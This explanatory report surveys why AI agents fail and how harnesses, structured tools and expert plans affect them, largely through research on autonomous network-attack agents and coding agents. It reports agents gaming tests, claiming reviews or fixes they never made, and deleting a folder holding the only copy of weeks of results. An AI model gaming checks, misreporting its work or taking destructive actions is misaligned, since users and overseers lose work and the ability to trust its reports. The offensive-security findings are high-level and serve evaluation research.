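An agent that stops just short of finishing a task can score the same as one that stops at the beginning. In Desai and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 built a C compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests and submitted it as final. The task required every test to pass, so the run scored zero.

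Early stopping was a fairly small part of the problem for these 2026 models. A language model sorted 526 failed runs by main cause:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted work did not function | 41.6% |
| The agent ran out of time | 31.4% |
| The agent tried to cheat the tests | 15.4% |
| The agent stopped early | 7.6% |
| The agent's own checks were inadequate | 4.0% |

The agents didn't know their time limits, which may have contributed to the timeouts. Poor checking was a factor more often than the last row shows, since 524 of the 526 runs had some gap in the agent's own testing.

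An agent working alone may also stop to ask a question that nobody is there to answer. In one of Lu and colleagues' tasks, the agent stopped to ask whether it should use linear analysis, although the user had asked for a test of a linear relationship. GPT-4o also sometimes refused to collect data from websites. Lu and colleagues think these behaviors explain why GPT-4o succeeded in only 45% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o mini.

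Refusals count as failures in a success rate, but they come from the provider's safety training or filters, so a more capable model may refuse just as often.

### Reports of success that did not happen

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a developer who asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. When the developer restarted the server, the same errors came back. The agent's code was discarding every database instruction because each block began with a comment. The agent had made the edit, but it reported the result without checking it.

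Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from randomly chosen coding sessions against the logs and found that 37% of the reports contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also studied 339 claims from cases where a user had objected and the agent had admitted the problem. Of these claims, 69% overstated how far the task had succeeded.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this under controlled conditions by asking 12 models to review file collections small enough to fit in every model's context window. A file counted as opened if the model received even one line found only in that file. Agents left at least one file unopened in 68% of the 1,140 runs, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The table gives the results of 100 runs with each of five models.

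| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43 | 10 | 5 | 42 |

Agents that wrongly claimed to have done a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

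One possible cause is training. Smyth and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its work, makes models more sensitive to what they predict graders will reward. A confident report may score better than an honest account of partial work. Smyth and colleagues didn't test this explanation in their own experiment.

Agents' admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their logs. Nine reports conflicted with the logs, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure did.

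Some agents fake the result. In 10.2% of Desai and colleagues' 1,300 runs, the agent submitted work meant to get around the tests, although the benchmark's defences caught every case the researchers identified.

### Faults outside the model

A run can also fail because a service is down, a firewall blocks a download, or the task needs a graphical window on a machine with no display. Engineers can fix these faults in the environment, but avoiding bad plans requires a better model, a better harness or help from a person.

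*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examines failure records from research papers and the code-sharing site GitHub. It counts 889 faults in agents, 668 in their environments and 36 that involved both. Almost half of the environment faults were failures of an external service or tool. The counts include only faults that people reported, so they don't show how often each kind happens in practice.

Faults outside the agents can distort a failure analysis if researchers don't exclude the affected runs. Desai and colleagues set aside 141 of 746 failed runs because the harness or environment crashed before the agent took any action. Wang and colleagues found a less obvious fault in 26 of the 58 failed runs in a public collection. In those 26, a provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had blamed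 a different agent in 21 of them.

It isn't always clear whether a problem comes from the environment or the agent. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, the disk filled up and the agent made room by deleting the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of weeks of experimental results. The run still counted as solved. The full disk was a fault of the environment, but deleting the folder was the agent's choice. A missing software package is also ambiguous if the agent could have installed it. A reasonable test is whether a skilled person with the same access could have finished the task.

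### What late-2026 models still get wrong

Basic errors in using tools have become rarer. Albayaydh and colleagues find the most convincing progress in single tool calls, short web tasks and narrowly defined coding tasks. The figures from the network logs are also dated. Claude Mythos Preview has finished the AI Security Institute's 32-step range, so it can follow a long chain of relevant steps, although a successful run may still contain plenty of irrelevant work.

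Agents still often make errors of judgement in open-ended work. *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 56 research projects that physicists had already carried out. Each model attempted every project three times, and none passed more than 46 of its 168 attempts. Physicists who reviewed the runs of GPT-6 Astra, a late-2026 OpenAI model, found that its main weaknesses were unrigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition. Execution errors and gaps in its physics knowledge mattered less.

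*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) reports that only 7.9% of the failures in 800 analyses of research runs were engineering problems, such as code that crashed. The most common failure, which appeared in 82.5% of the analyses, was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which an agent recognises a flaw in its work but doesn't fix it. Requiring these agents to deal with the mistakes they found before they can finish would probably help more than reminding them to look for mistakes.

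Agents also continue to misreport their work. Smyth and colleagues cite an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions in which inaccurate reports made up 23% of the episodes where an agent's behaviour departed from what its user wanted. Yang and colleagues note that this share has grown over time. Agents may be misreporting their work more often, or their other failures may just have declined faster than misreporting has.

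## Tools that carry out whole steps

With structured tools, the model no longer has to get every low-level command right. In the database migration, a single function copies the orders table. It chooses the export options, converts the dates, retries if the connection drops and compares the counts. It then returns a short result to the model and saves the details, such as the table's date format, in the store of known facts.

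This leaves the model with fewer chances to make a mistake. Suppose the migration has ten steps of eight commands each, and the model gets 97% of its commands right. The p^n formula gives it about a 9% chance of getting through all 80 commands without an error. If the model only has to choose the ten steps, still with 97% accuracy, and the function for each step works 99.5% of the time, the chance rises to 70%.

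The functions have to be right, though. A copy function that assumes dates start with the month will corrupt every table that puts the day first, even though the counts will still match.

### How Incalmo divides the work

The most detailed test of this idea is Incalmo, the network-testing system that Singer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built. Its model can choose from five tasks: scan a network, move to another machine, gain more control over a machine, search a machine for information, and copy data out. The researchers based these tasks on the stages security professionals use to describe an intrusion.

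The model specifies tasks by writing short Python functions. A function can contain a loop, so the model can use one function to specify the same task for dozens of machines. Incalmo carries out the tasks and returns the results or errors, and the model then writes its next function. The run ends when the model signals that it has finished or time runs out.

Three services support the model and the code that carries out its tasks. The first is a store of everything the run has revealed about the network, which Incalmo updates after each task. The second uses this store to find routes that could lead to a given machine. The third keeps a connection open to every machine the agent has entered. Without these connections, the best raw-shell agent often had to repeat its original attack each time it ran a command on a machine, and this became less reliable as the chain of machines grew.

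Each part addresses one of the failures that Singer and colleagues had seen in the logs of raw-shell runs:

| Failure with a raw shell | Part of Incalmo | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant work | Five tasks and the route service | The model picks from a few useful steps and can look up where they lead |
| The right step, done wrongly | Tested code for each task | The model no longer writes the commands |
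| Unreliable access to machines already entered | Connection service | Later steps don't depend on repeating the attack |
| Lost facts | Queryable store | Long outputs stay out of the model's context |

Nothing in the design prevents an agent from stopping early or choosing a poor plan, because those decisions still belong to the model.

### Forty simulated networks

To test Incalmo, the researchers built MHBench, a set of 40 simulated networks with 22 to 50 machines each. They designed ten by hand, drawing on earlier research and reports of real attacks, including the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax. A program generated the other 30 by varying the layout, the weaknesses and the location of the targets. The targets were data files in ten networks and control of important machines in the other 30. Each network had 2 to 48 targets, and a separate program checked that every target in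 the generated networks was reachable.

Singer and colleagues first ran five other systems on the ten hand-designed networks. Three were autonomous agents, and one recommended commands for a person to type in. The fifth had no language model and chose from a library of more than 1,000 ready-made actions. Only the raw-shell agent with an expert-written prompt obtained any data, and on only two of the networks. The system without a language model often attacked the machine it was running on, so a large library of working actions was not enough without a better way to choose among them.

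The researchers then compared this raw-shell agent with Incalmo on all 40 networks. Both used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and had five trials of up to 75 minutes on each network.

| Result over five trials | Incalmo | Raw shell |
|---|---|---|
| At least one target in at least one trial | 37 networks | 3 networks |
| At least one target in every trial | 28 networks | 0 |
| At least half of the targets, all trials combined | 21 networks | 0 |
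| Every target, all trials combined | 9 networks | 0 |

The paper's main result is that agents found at least one target on 37 networks with Incalmo and on 3 with the raw shell, a pass@5 of 93% and 8%. This measure is lenient because an agent needs only one target in one of its five trials. The second row gives pass^5, which requires success in all five trials. It was 70% with Incalmo and zero with the raw shell, which is stronger evidence that the tools made the agent reliable. But even with all five trials combined, the agent with Incalmo found every target on fewer than a quarter of the networks.

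Many of the remaining failures were planning mistakes. On the three networks where Incalmo got nothing, the agent needed to scan from outside and again from inside, but the model didn't seem to account for the two scans giving different results. On some other networks, it took one target and stopped. In many trials, the model never requested the further paths that the route service could have listed.

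### What happens without each part

Singer and colleagues also tested versions of Incalmo with parts removed, using the ten hand-designed networks and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. One version kept the store and the route service but replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 smaller ready-made actions, such as reading a file. With that version, no model obtained any target on any network.

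This suggests that working commands aren't enough if the model still has to assemble each step from small pieces. However, limiting the agent to these 19 actions may explain part of the failure, since the raw-shell agent, which could run any command, had obtained data on two of the same networks.

In another version, the models kept the five tasks but could no longer query the store or the route service. Each succeeded on one to five fewer networks. The code that carried out the tasks could still use both services, so this drop understates what the services contribute to the whole system.

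The choice of model mattered much less than the tools. With the full Incalmo system, every model succeeded on between six and nine of the ten networks. The smaller models together succeeded on nine, compared with two for larger models using a raw shell. On the network based on the Equifax breach, Claude Haiku 3.5, a small 2024 model, copied the data from every database with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 with a raw shell got data from one.

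These results support Singer and colleagues' view that the planning level matters more than model size, but the tools may also have made the task too easy to reveal differences between the models. A model that only has to choose among five tasks has little chance to show that it is better at other things. The smaller models were also sometimes less efficient. In one trial, Haiku 3.5 took over all 15 web servers twice and wasted 35 minutes.

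The last experiment examined whether a model could replace the tested code. Claude Sonnet 3.5 remained the planner, but another copy of the same model carried out each task by writing low-level commands, with at most ten interactions per task. The system failed on all three networks the researchers tried when models carried out all five kinds of task, but succeeded on all three when a model handled only the movement between machines and tested code did the rest. The researchers saw similar results with Sonnet 4.

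The p^n formula gives one possible explanation. If a model could carry out each of the five kinds of task 60% of the time, an attack that needed all five would succeed about 8% of the time. If tested code reliably handled four of them, the attack would succeed 60% of the time. The researchers set a limit of ten interactions to save money, which may also have cut off some tasks that a model could have finished.

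So dividing the work between a planner and several executors didn't help by itself. The improvement depended on executors that worked, which for these models meant executors written in ordinary code.

### How far the result applies

The tools had an advantage because the same researchers built both the toolkit and the networks. In a June 2025 post about the first ten networks, Anthropic acknowledged that some of the tools were made with those scenarios in mind, and that threatening real networks would require new tools. In that earlier round of tests, models using Incalmo fully compromised five of the ten networks and partly compromised four more.

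The 30 generated networks added later partly address this concern, since nobody designed tools for their layouts. But they combine known kinds of weakness in new ways, and Incalmo's code searches a library of attacks on known weaknesses. The networks are therefore a much better test of whether a model can find its way through an unfamiliar network than of whether the tools can handle an unfamiliar weakness. A company has a similar problem if its migration functions work on every table its engineers expected, but the agent finds one in a format that none of the functions support.

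The networks also had no active defenders, so an agent could scan noisily, repeat a failed attack and take over the same server twice without being blocked. A defender might easily recognise the standard methods built into the tools. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, discussed below, defenders stopped a newer agent completely, although that agent didn't use Incalmo.

The comparison with the raw shell still has some use, because both agents used the same model on the same networks, and the raw-shell agent also benefited from the known weaknesses and the lack of defenders. But Incalmo gave the model working commands, expert knowledge of which attack fits which weakness, and a memory outside its context, all at once. The results on the 37 networks show only the combined value of these, on networks that suited them. A toolkit that covered only half of the weaknesses would probably have done much worse.

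### A later model with only a shell

If the tools were making up for skills the models lacked, a more skilled model should need them less. Anthropic tested this by running newer Claude models on nine of the hand-designed kinds of network with only a raw shell and standard security software. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025) reports that Sonnet 4.5 matched or outperformed earlier Claude models on almost every measure. It was the first of these models to obtain targets on a 30-machine type of network that Singer and colleagues call "Dumbbell". With Incalmo, all ten of the older models in Singer and colleagues' tests had obtained at least one target on this type of network.

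In *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a January 2026 announcement from Anthropic that gives more detail about the network based on the Equifax breach. According to the announcement, Sonnet 4.5 copied all of the simulated personal data on this network in two of five trials, using only a shell.

A page that accompanied the announcement compares three runs on this network. Claude Sonnet 3.5 with a raw shell looked through files on its own machine and never scanned the target network. It concluded that its environment was too restricted and gave up. With Incalmo, the same model copied the data from all 48 databases. Sonnet 4.5 with a raw shell immediately recognised the weakness in the web server, wrote a working attack from memory and reached the databases through that server.

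Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 3.5 could reason about strategy but lacked the technical knowledge and problem-solving ability to act without help. The tools made up for what it lacked, and Sonnet 4.5 later acquired part of that ability itself.

The later model, Sonnet 4.5, had this skill only partly. Without the toolkit, it made no meaningful progress on five of the nine networks. The weakness in the Equifax network had been public since 2017 and is well documented, so recalling it is much easier than finding an obscure one. Even on this network, the model succeeded in only two of five trials, which is a pass@1 of 40% and a pass^2 of 10%. With so few trials, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

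It's also unclear how much of the data the successful runs obtained. The announcement refers to all the personal data, but the accompanying page lists "2+ database files" for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 48 for the older model with Incalmo. If the lower figure is typical, the newer model reached the databases but was much less thorough.

Anthropic's comparison also leaves out Sonnet 4.5 with the toolkit. Sonnet 4.5 needed less help than Sonnet 3.5 to get into this network, but it might also have done better with the toolkit, perhaps by finding the targets that earlier models missed. So we can't tell from these runs whether the gap between agents with and without the toolkit had narrowed.

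The system card suggests that specialised harnesses will become less necessary as models improve. It also treats the five failures as evidence of a critical gap in the model's ability to carry out an attack mostly by itself. Both readings fit the evidence from September 2025.

### Newer models and unfamiliar networks

In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on eight networks from MHBench. The agent had a shell and standard security software, but not Incalmo. In one-hour sessions, it captured 67 of 164 flags (41%). It found every flag on the four small and medium networks, 20 of 30 on one large network, 8 of 25 on another, and apparently none on the other two large networks.

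These figures can't be compared directly with Singer and colleagues' results. Some of the eight networks are smaller than the originals, including a six-machine version of the Equifax network, and flags were placed on ordinary machines as well as those with valuable data. On the large network where the agent captured 20 flags, it did so in 22 minutes but never found the route to the databases, which held the other ten. If only data from the databases had counted, this run would have scored zero.

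Opus 4.6 could finish the smaller networks with a general set of tools, while earlier agents using a raw shell could rarely finish the original versions. On the larger networks, Opus 4.6 could miss a whole section, much as Sonnet 4 did with Incalmo when it failed to scan again from inside.

The researchers also added AI defenders on two of the networks. Without a defender, the attacker had captured all six flags on one network and 20 of 30 on the other. It captured none when one defender controlled every machine or when each machine had its own. On the larger network, however, the defenders stopped the attacker by blocking connections so broadly that every server became unreachable, which few companies could accept. Defending only one machine made little difference there, because the attacker could use another machine with the same weakness.

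Most of the paper's authors work at Alias Robotics, a security company whose own model was one of the two defenders.

RangeBench, a larger benchmark from August 2026, helps show what newer models lack. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes its 287 different attack chains, each placed in four versions of a network. Four models attempted them with three levels of information. Results were fairly similar at the first two levels, but every model did substantially better at the third, where it was told which services to target and what their weaknesses were.

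A store of facts like Incalmo's could supply some of this information, but only after the agent or its tools had found it. The RangeBench results suggest that newer models still fail many runs because they don't find the right facts. Even with full information, though, GPT-5.6-Luna completed only 23.5% of the chains. For all four models, success was about ten percentage points lower on the largest versions of the networks than on the smallest.

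These models could therefore still benefit from a tool that searches a network systematically, including from machines the agent has just entered, and from one that carries out steps reliably once the agent knows what to do. Incalmo's code carries out the steps, but it mostly leaves the model to decide where to search, and those decisions caused Incalmo's three complete failures.

### An interface for programming

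Software engineering made a similar change earlier, and the record there is clearer. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) describes a set of commands designed for a language model that fixes bugs in existing software. A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, a search command returned a short list of matches, and an editing command rejected changes that would break the program's syntax. These commands fall between a raw shell and Incalmo's tasks, since none of them carries out a whole bug fix.

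SWE-bench Lite is a set of 300 bugs from real projects. GPT-4 Turbo solved 18% of them with these commands and 11% with an ordinary shell. Without the syntax check, it solved 15%. When the viewer showed whole files, it solved 12.7%, probably because so much irrelevant text entered its context.

A poorly designed tool could be worse than none. When the agent had to step through search results one at a time, it solved 12%, compared with 15.7% when it had no special search command. It tended to go through every result, which used up its budget and context.

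In 2025 the same research group released a replacement called mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of Python and a shell as its only tool. With Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bugs that people had checked. A better model with almost no interface therefore did much better than an older model with a carefully designed one. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two sets of bugs differ, but the improvement is far too large to come from easier bugs alone.

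The same model, Sonnet 4, succeeded on only 3 of Singer and colleagues' 40 networks with a raw shell, so it could do without special tools when fixing bugs but not when attacking a network. This is probably because models have seen an enormous amount of code in training, and because software projects usually give an agent frequent feedback. The agent can run the program, read an error message and try again. In the network runs, it often couldn't tell whether an attack had failed because it was badly written or because the server had no weakness.

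Users of newer coding models still value the software around the model, known as the harness. In November 2025, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reported a survey of 18 of its technical staff, most of them among the company's heaviest users of Claude Code. A majority said they would rather lose Opus 4.5 than Claude Code. Anthropic took this as a sign that the harness contributed more to their productivity than the model did. But staff who lost Opus 4.5 could presumably have taken a small step back to an earlier Claude model, while those who lost Claude Code would have lost the whole harness and had to change how they worked.

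## Specialised harnesses and plain coding agents

Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are plain coding agents, general-purpose command-line programs that people can use as shipped. A specialised harness adds parts built for one kind of work, such as a planner with instructions for finding weaknesses in websites. Developers of specialised harnesses often report high scores, but many of these harnesses also use newer models than earlier systems did. Researchers have to test the same model with and without the extra parts to find out what those parts contribute.

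### Planner, executor and evaluator

Many specialised harnesses divide the work among several copies of a model, each with its own instructions. In the fullest version of Bouchari and colleagues' harness for web security puzzles, one agent first explores the website and reports what it finds. A planner uses the report to decide what kind of weakness the site probably has, and writes a plan. An executor then carries out the plan by running commands and short programs, giving a reason for each.

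The evaluator scores that reason before the command runs. If the score is low, it blocks the command and returns written feedback, up to three times for each action. The evaluator doesn't see the whole record of the run, so without a plan it judges each action in isolation. In the database migration, it might approve a command to switch the website over because the command itself is correct. With the plan, it can see that comparing the record counts comes first.

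Anthropic describes a similar design for building whole applications. The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a product specification that omits most technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into the other agents' work. Before each stage, the coding agent and the evaluator agree on what counts as finished. The evaluator then clicks through the running application as a user would and sends back a list of bugs.

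Anthropic's evaluator therefore checks the results of actions, while the one in the security harness checks what the agent plans to do. Checking results gives the evaluator evidence from outside the model, but it comes too late if nobody can undo the action. Both evaluators are language models and make mistakes. The first version of Anthropic's evaluator found real bugs but dismissed them as minor and approved the work. The engineer had to rewrite its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable.

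### Thirty puzzles, three runs each

Bouchari and colleagues added the parts one at a time, using GPT-5 throughout. They had solved all 30 puzzles by hand, so they could see where each run went wrong. The added parts made GPT-5 more consistent but didn't raise the number of puzzles it could solve.

| Result over three runs | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
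| Puzzles solved once | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Puzzles solved twice | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Puzzles solved three times | 12 | 14 | 16 |
| Successful runs out of 90 | 45 | 50 | 53 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 56% | 59% |
| pass@3 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| pass^3 | 40% | 47% | 53% |
| Average steps, without the evaluator's | 31.6 | 28.8 | 24.1 |
| Average cost | $0.90 | $0.64 | $0.59 |
| Average time | 5.6 minutes | 13.3 minutes | 15.4 minutes |

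Every version scored 63% when only the best of the three runs was counted, so the planner and evaluator made no difference by that measure. They helped on puzzles that GPT-5 could already solve some of the time. The executor alone failed at least once on 7 of the 19 puzzles it could solve, and the full version failed at least once on 3.

The full version also cost 34% less than the executor alone, mostly because its failures were shorter. Successful runs took about 11 steps in every version. When the executor failed on its own, it tended to try one unlikely idea after another until it reached its 50-step limit. In one run, it found a way past a website's filter but spent most of its remaining steps searching image files for the flag. With a plan, unsuccessful runs stopped after about 40 steps on average. However, the full version took nearly three times as long, because the planner and evaluator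 ran even on easy puzzles.

Most failures happened at the planning stage. The planner identified the right kind of weakness in 23 puzzles, and the full version solved 19 of those. Three of the other four needed a web browser, which the agents didn't have. In the remaining seven puzzles, neither the planner nor Claude Code recognised the weakness. Some of these involved flaws in a site's business rules, but the agents kept looking for common technical mistakes.

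Claude Code, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, attempted each puzzle only once because of usage limits. Its pass@1 of 63% was slightly higher than the full version's 59%, but pass^3 can't be calculated from one run per puzzle. It cost about twice as much per puzzle as the full version and took less than a third of the time. A plain agent can therefore compete with a specialised harness, but we can't tell from this comparison what a planner and evaluator would add to Opus 4.5.

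### Plain agents on matched models

In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three plain coding agents, all with GPT-5, twice on the full set of 104 web challenges from which the 30 puzzles came. Codex solved 70 challenges in each pass, OpenCode solved 57 and 54, and Pi solved 58 and 46.

They then compared Codex with the published scores of two specialised systems. MAPTA, which has separate agents for coordinating, attacking and validating, solved 76.9% with GPT-5, compared with Codex's average of 67.3%. PentestGPT V2 solved 85% with GPT-5.2, compared with 79.8% for Codex. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), which introduced PentestGPT V2, describes a planner that estimates the difficulty of each line of attack and uses the estimates to decide which to pursue.

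These leads of 9.6 and 5.2 points are uncertain. Dhakal and colleagues didn't rerun the specialised systems, which had different budgets, and they had to repair about 40 of the challenges. Luck also plays a part, since the two Codex passes with GPT-5.2 disagreed on 18 challenges. If two equally good systems disagreed on that many, one would lead by six or more challenges about a quarter of the time, so luck could explain PentestGPT V2's lead of about five. MAPTA's lead of ten is harder to attribute to luck.

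The size of MAPTA's lead also depends on which plain agent is the baseline. It would have been nearly 24 points against OpenCode.

Written advice didn't have the same effect as a specialised harness. Codex's average fell from 70 challenges to 61 with one version of the security instructions and 64 with another, and the runs cost more.

MAPTA was also cheaper than Codex, at $0.21 per challenge to Codex's $0.27. Over two passes, Codex solved 81 different challenges, one more than MAPTA, but those two passes cost $55, compared with $21 for MAPTA's published run. Codex's unsuccessful runs cost $0.51 on average and its successful ones $0.15, so a harness that stops hopeless runs early can save a lot of money.

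Newer models improved Codex by more than either specialised system's lead:

| Model in Codex | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67% | 78% | 57% | $27.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80% | 88% | 71% | $50.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92% | 95% | 89% | $69.53 |

The pass^2 figures follow from the published counts. With GPT-5.2, Codex solved 84 challenges in one pass, 82 in the other and 92 in at least one, so it solved 74 in both. A better model made the agent much more consistent without any added structure. GPT-5.5 had a higher spending limit, but it solved 89 of the 104 challenges within GPT-5's limit of $0.75 each. It may also have seen more about this public benchmark in training, which would inflate its score.

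With the same GPT-5, Codex solved 72% of the challenges that involved cross-site scripting, the browser-based weakness that had defeated every agent in Bouchari and colleagues' tests. It also solved 79% of those that involved business rules. These results cast doubt on their conclusion that the shared limit of 19 puzzles pointed to fundamental limits in how language models reason about security. The full set may include easier examples, but the lack of a browser and the 50-step limit probably explain a good part of the earlier failures.

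### Whether stronger models need less structure

One view is that structure will keep making agents more consistent and cheaper to run, whichever model they use. *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* supports this view, arguing that agents of all kinds misjudge how difficult a task is and that better models alone don't fix this.

The competing view is that each part of a harness makes up for a weakness in the model and becomes needless overhead once newer models no longer have that weakness. Anthropic writes that every component "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own".

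Anthropic's own experience falls in between. With Opus 4.5, a single agent built a program for making video games, but the games didn't respond to the controls. The full harness produced a working program, at more than 20 times the cost. With Opus 4.6, the engineer could stop dividing the work into stages. The evaluator still caught missing features on difficult projects, but was no longer needed for work the model could do reliably. The engineer kept the planner because without it the agent built less ambitious applications. These observations come from one engineer's judgement of a few projects, so they are weak evidence about agents in general.

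Results on bug fixing mostly support the dead-weight view. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored from 33.6% to 53.6% on SWE-bench Verified depending on the harness, while Opus 4 and 4.5 varied only from 73.2% to 77.6%. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with the minimal mini-SWE-agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks. OpenCode's advantage fell from 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max.

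METR also found in February 2026 that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex didn't have clearly longer time horizons than they did in METR's general harnesses. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the fourth step, and submitted it anyway. A plan can therefore make an agent less likely to change course.

On more open-ended work, stronger models sometimes benefit more from structure. When the task was to write a whole program from scratch, Hu and colleagues found that only the strongest models consistently did better with OpenCode. They also added individual parts to mini-SWE-agent and measured the change in score:

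| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents designed for this task | +5.9 points | +4.5 points |
| File tools | +4.6 points | +3.5 points |
| Written task list | Small gain | Small gain |
| General software helper agents | Loss | Loss |
| Shortening the record | −4.9 points | −3.9 points |

Helpers designed for the task raised the score and general ones lowered it, so specialisation mattered more here than the number of agents. The loss from shortening the record is consistent with agents losing facts in long runs.

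Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before running the experiment that stronger models would depend less on the harness. The prediction failed on the harder questions, where Opus 4.7 answered 56% correctly in a simple loop and 84% with a planner, an actor and a rater. But the simple loop had different web tools, which may explain part of the gap. The gap also halves to 14 points if crashes caused by a provider count as failures. For GPT-5.5, the best and worst harnesses were only 6 points apart.

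A strong model's performance can depend on its harness even when the model doesn't need a more structured one. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), Opus 4.7 scored higher in a minimal harness than in Claude Code (62.2%) or the feature-rich Hermes Agent (64.6%). The weaker MiniMax-M2.7 scored between 56% and 58% in all the harnesses.

An unsuitable harness can also greatly reduce a strong model's success rate. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 68% of a small set of bugs with SWE-agent, a harness built for fixing bugs, and 34% with a general-purpose harness.

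### Checking whether the harness made the difference

Many harness comparisons use single runs, so some of the differences may be noise. To test this, Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent and repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 difficult bug-fixing tasks, switching the harness typically changed 13% of the outcomes, as did rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. Claude Opus 5.5 solved between 36 and 38 of the 45 tasks in every run, whichever harness it used.

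Some differences were too large to be noise, but they depended on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B on a larger set of 445 tasks, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two harnesses, apparently because it didn't continue responses that had reached a length limit. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 45 difficult tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. Because all three harnesses are general-purpose, these results provide little evidence about planners and evaluators designed for a particular task.

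The harness can also affect cost more than success. Liu and Han found that the most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as the Goose harness, while success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points. The true gap in tokens is likely to be much smaller, because Goose probably counts them differently. Its figures work out to fewer than 800 tokens per turn, although agents normally resend the whole record of the session at every turn.

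Even if the gap between specialised harnesses and plain coding agents shrinks steadily as models improve, that trend can be misleading. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, tested five harnesses, including one they had built, with small open-weight models. The best harness's advantage appeared to shrink as model size increased when scores were close to the maximum, but appeared to grow when one harness was too demanding for any of the small models. Codex with GPT-5.5 already solves 92% of the 104 web challenges, so a specialised harness could add at most 8 percentage points there, even if it were very useful on harder work.

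To decide between the two views, researchers would need to run an older and a newer model with and without the same added structure, several times each, on tasks that the newer model often fails. If structure still improves consistency, the newer model will have a higher pass^k with it, even where pass@k is the same. If structure no longer helps, pass^k will be the same too, and the structure will only add cost and time. Bouchari and colleagues came close to this test, but they ran the older GPT-4.1 only with the bare executor.

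Researchers would also need to remove parts one at a time, because the useful part may not be the one the designers expected. Wang and Huang built their harness around six checks that run before it accepts a task as finished. Switching off all six made no clear difference to the average score at any model size, but removing a simple rule against repeated actions cut the smallest model's score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1.

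## Giving the agent an expert's plan

The planners in specialised harnesses are language models, so their plans contain only what the model knows or has learned during the run. A person who has done the job before can add more. For the database migration, an engineer might list ten subgoals, starting with the backup and ending with the switch to the new database, and write a test for each subgoal. One test might check that no order has a future date, which would reveal at least some of the swapped days and months that a count of records would miss.

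Unlike a structured tool, a plan doesn't carry out any steps for the agent. It is also fixed before the run, so it can't deal with problems that the engineer who wrote it didn't foresee. A person who steps in during the run can. If one table stores dates in a format the engineer has never seen, the agent has to notice that by itself.

### Three modes on a company network

Mamun and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada and the University of Windsor, measured how much an expert plan helps agents attack a simulated company network. In both scenarios, the agent starts with access to one computer and has to gain higher access rights and read a protected file elsewhere. The expert plan has nine steps for the first scenario and ten for the second, which involves more moves between machines. Each step has a goal, a reason and a test.

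The researchers ran each of five models from late 2025 in up to three modes: with the expert plan, with a plan and tests the agent wrote itself, and unguided. An unguided agent got only the goal and a description of its starting point, so it had to map the network before it could list its tasks. In every run, another copy of the same model judged whether each step was complete.

The table gives the number of steps completed out of the number on the list.

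| Model | Scenario 1: expert plan | Scenario 1: own plan | Scenario 1: unguided | Scenario 2: expert plan | Scenario 2: own plan | Scenario 2: unguided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
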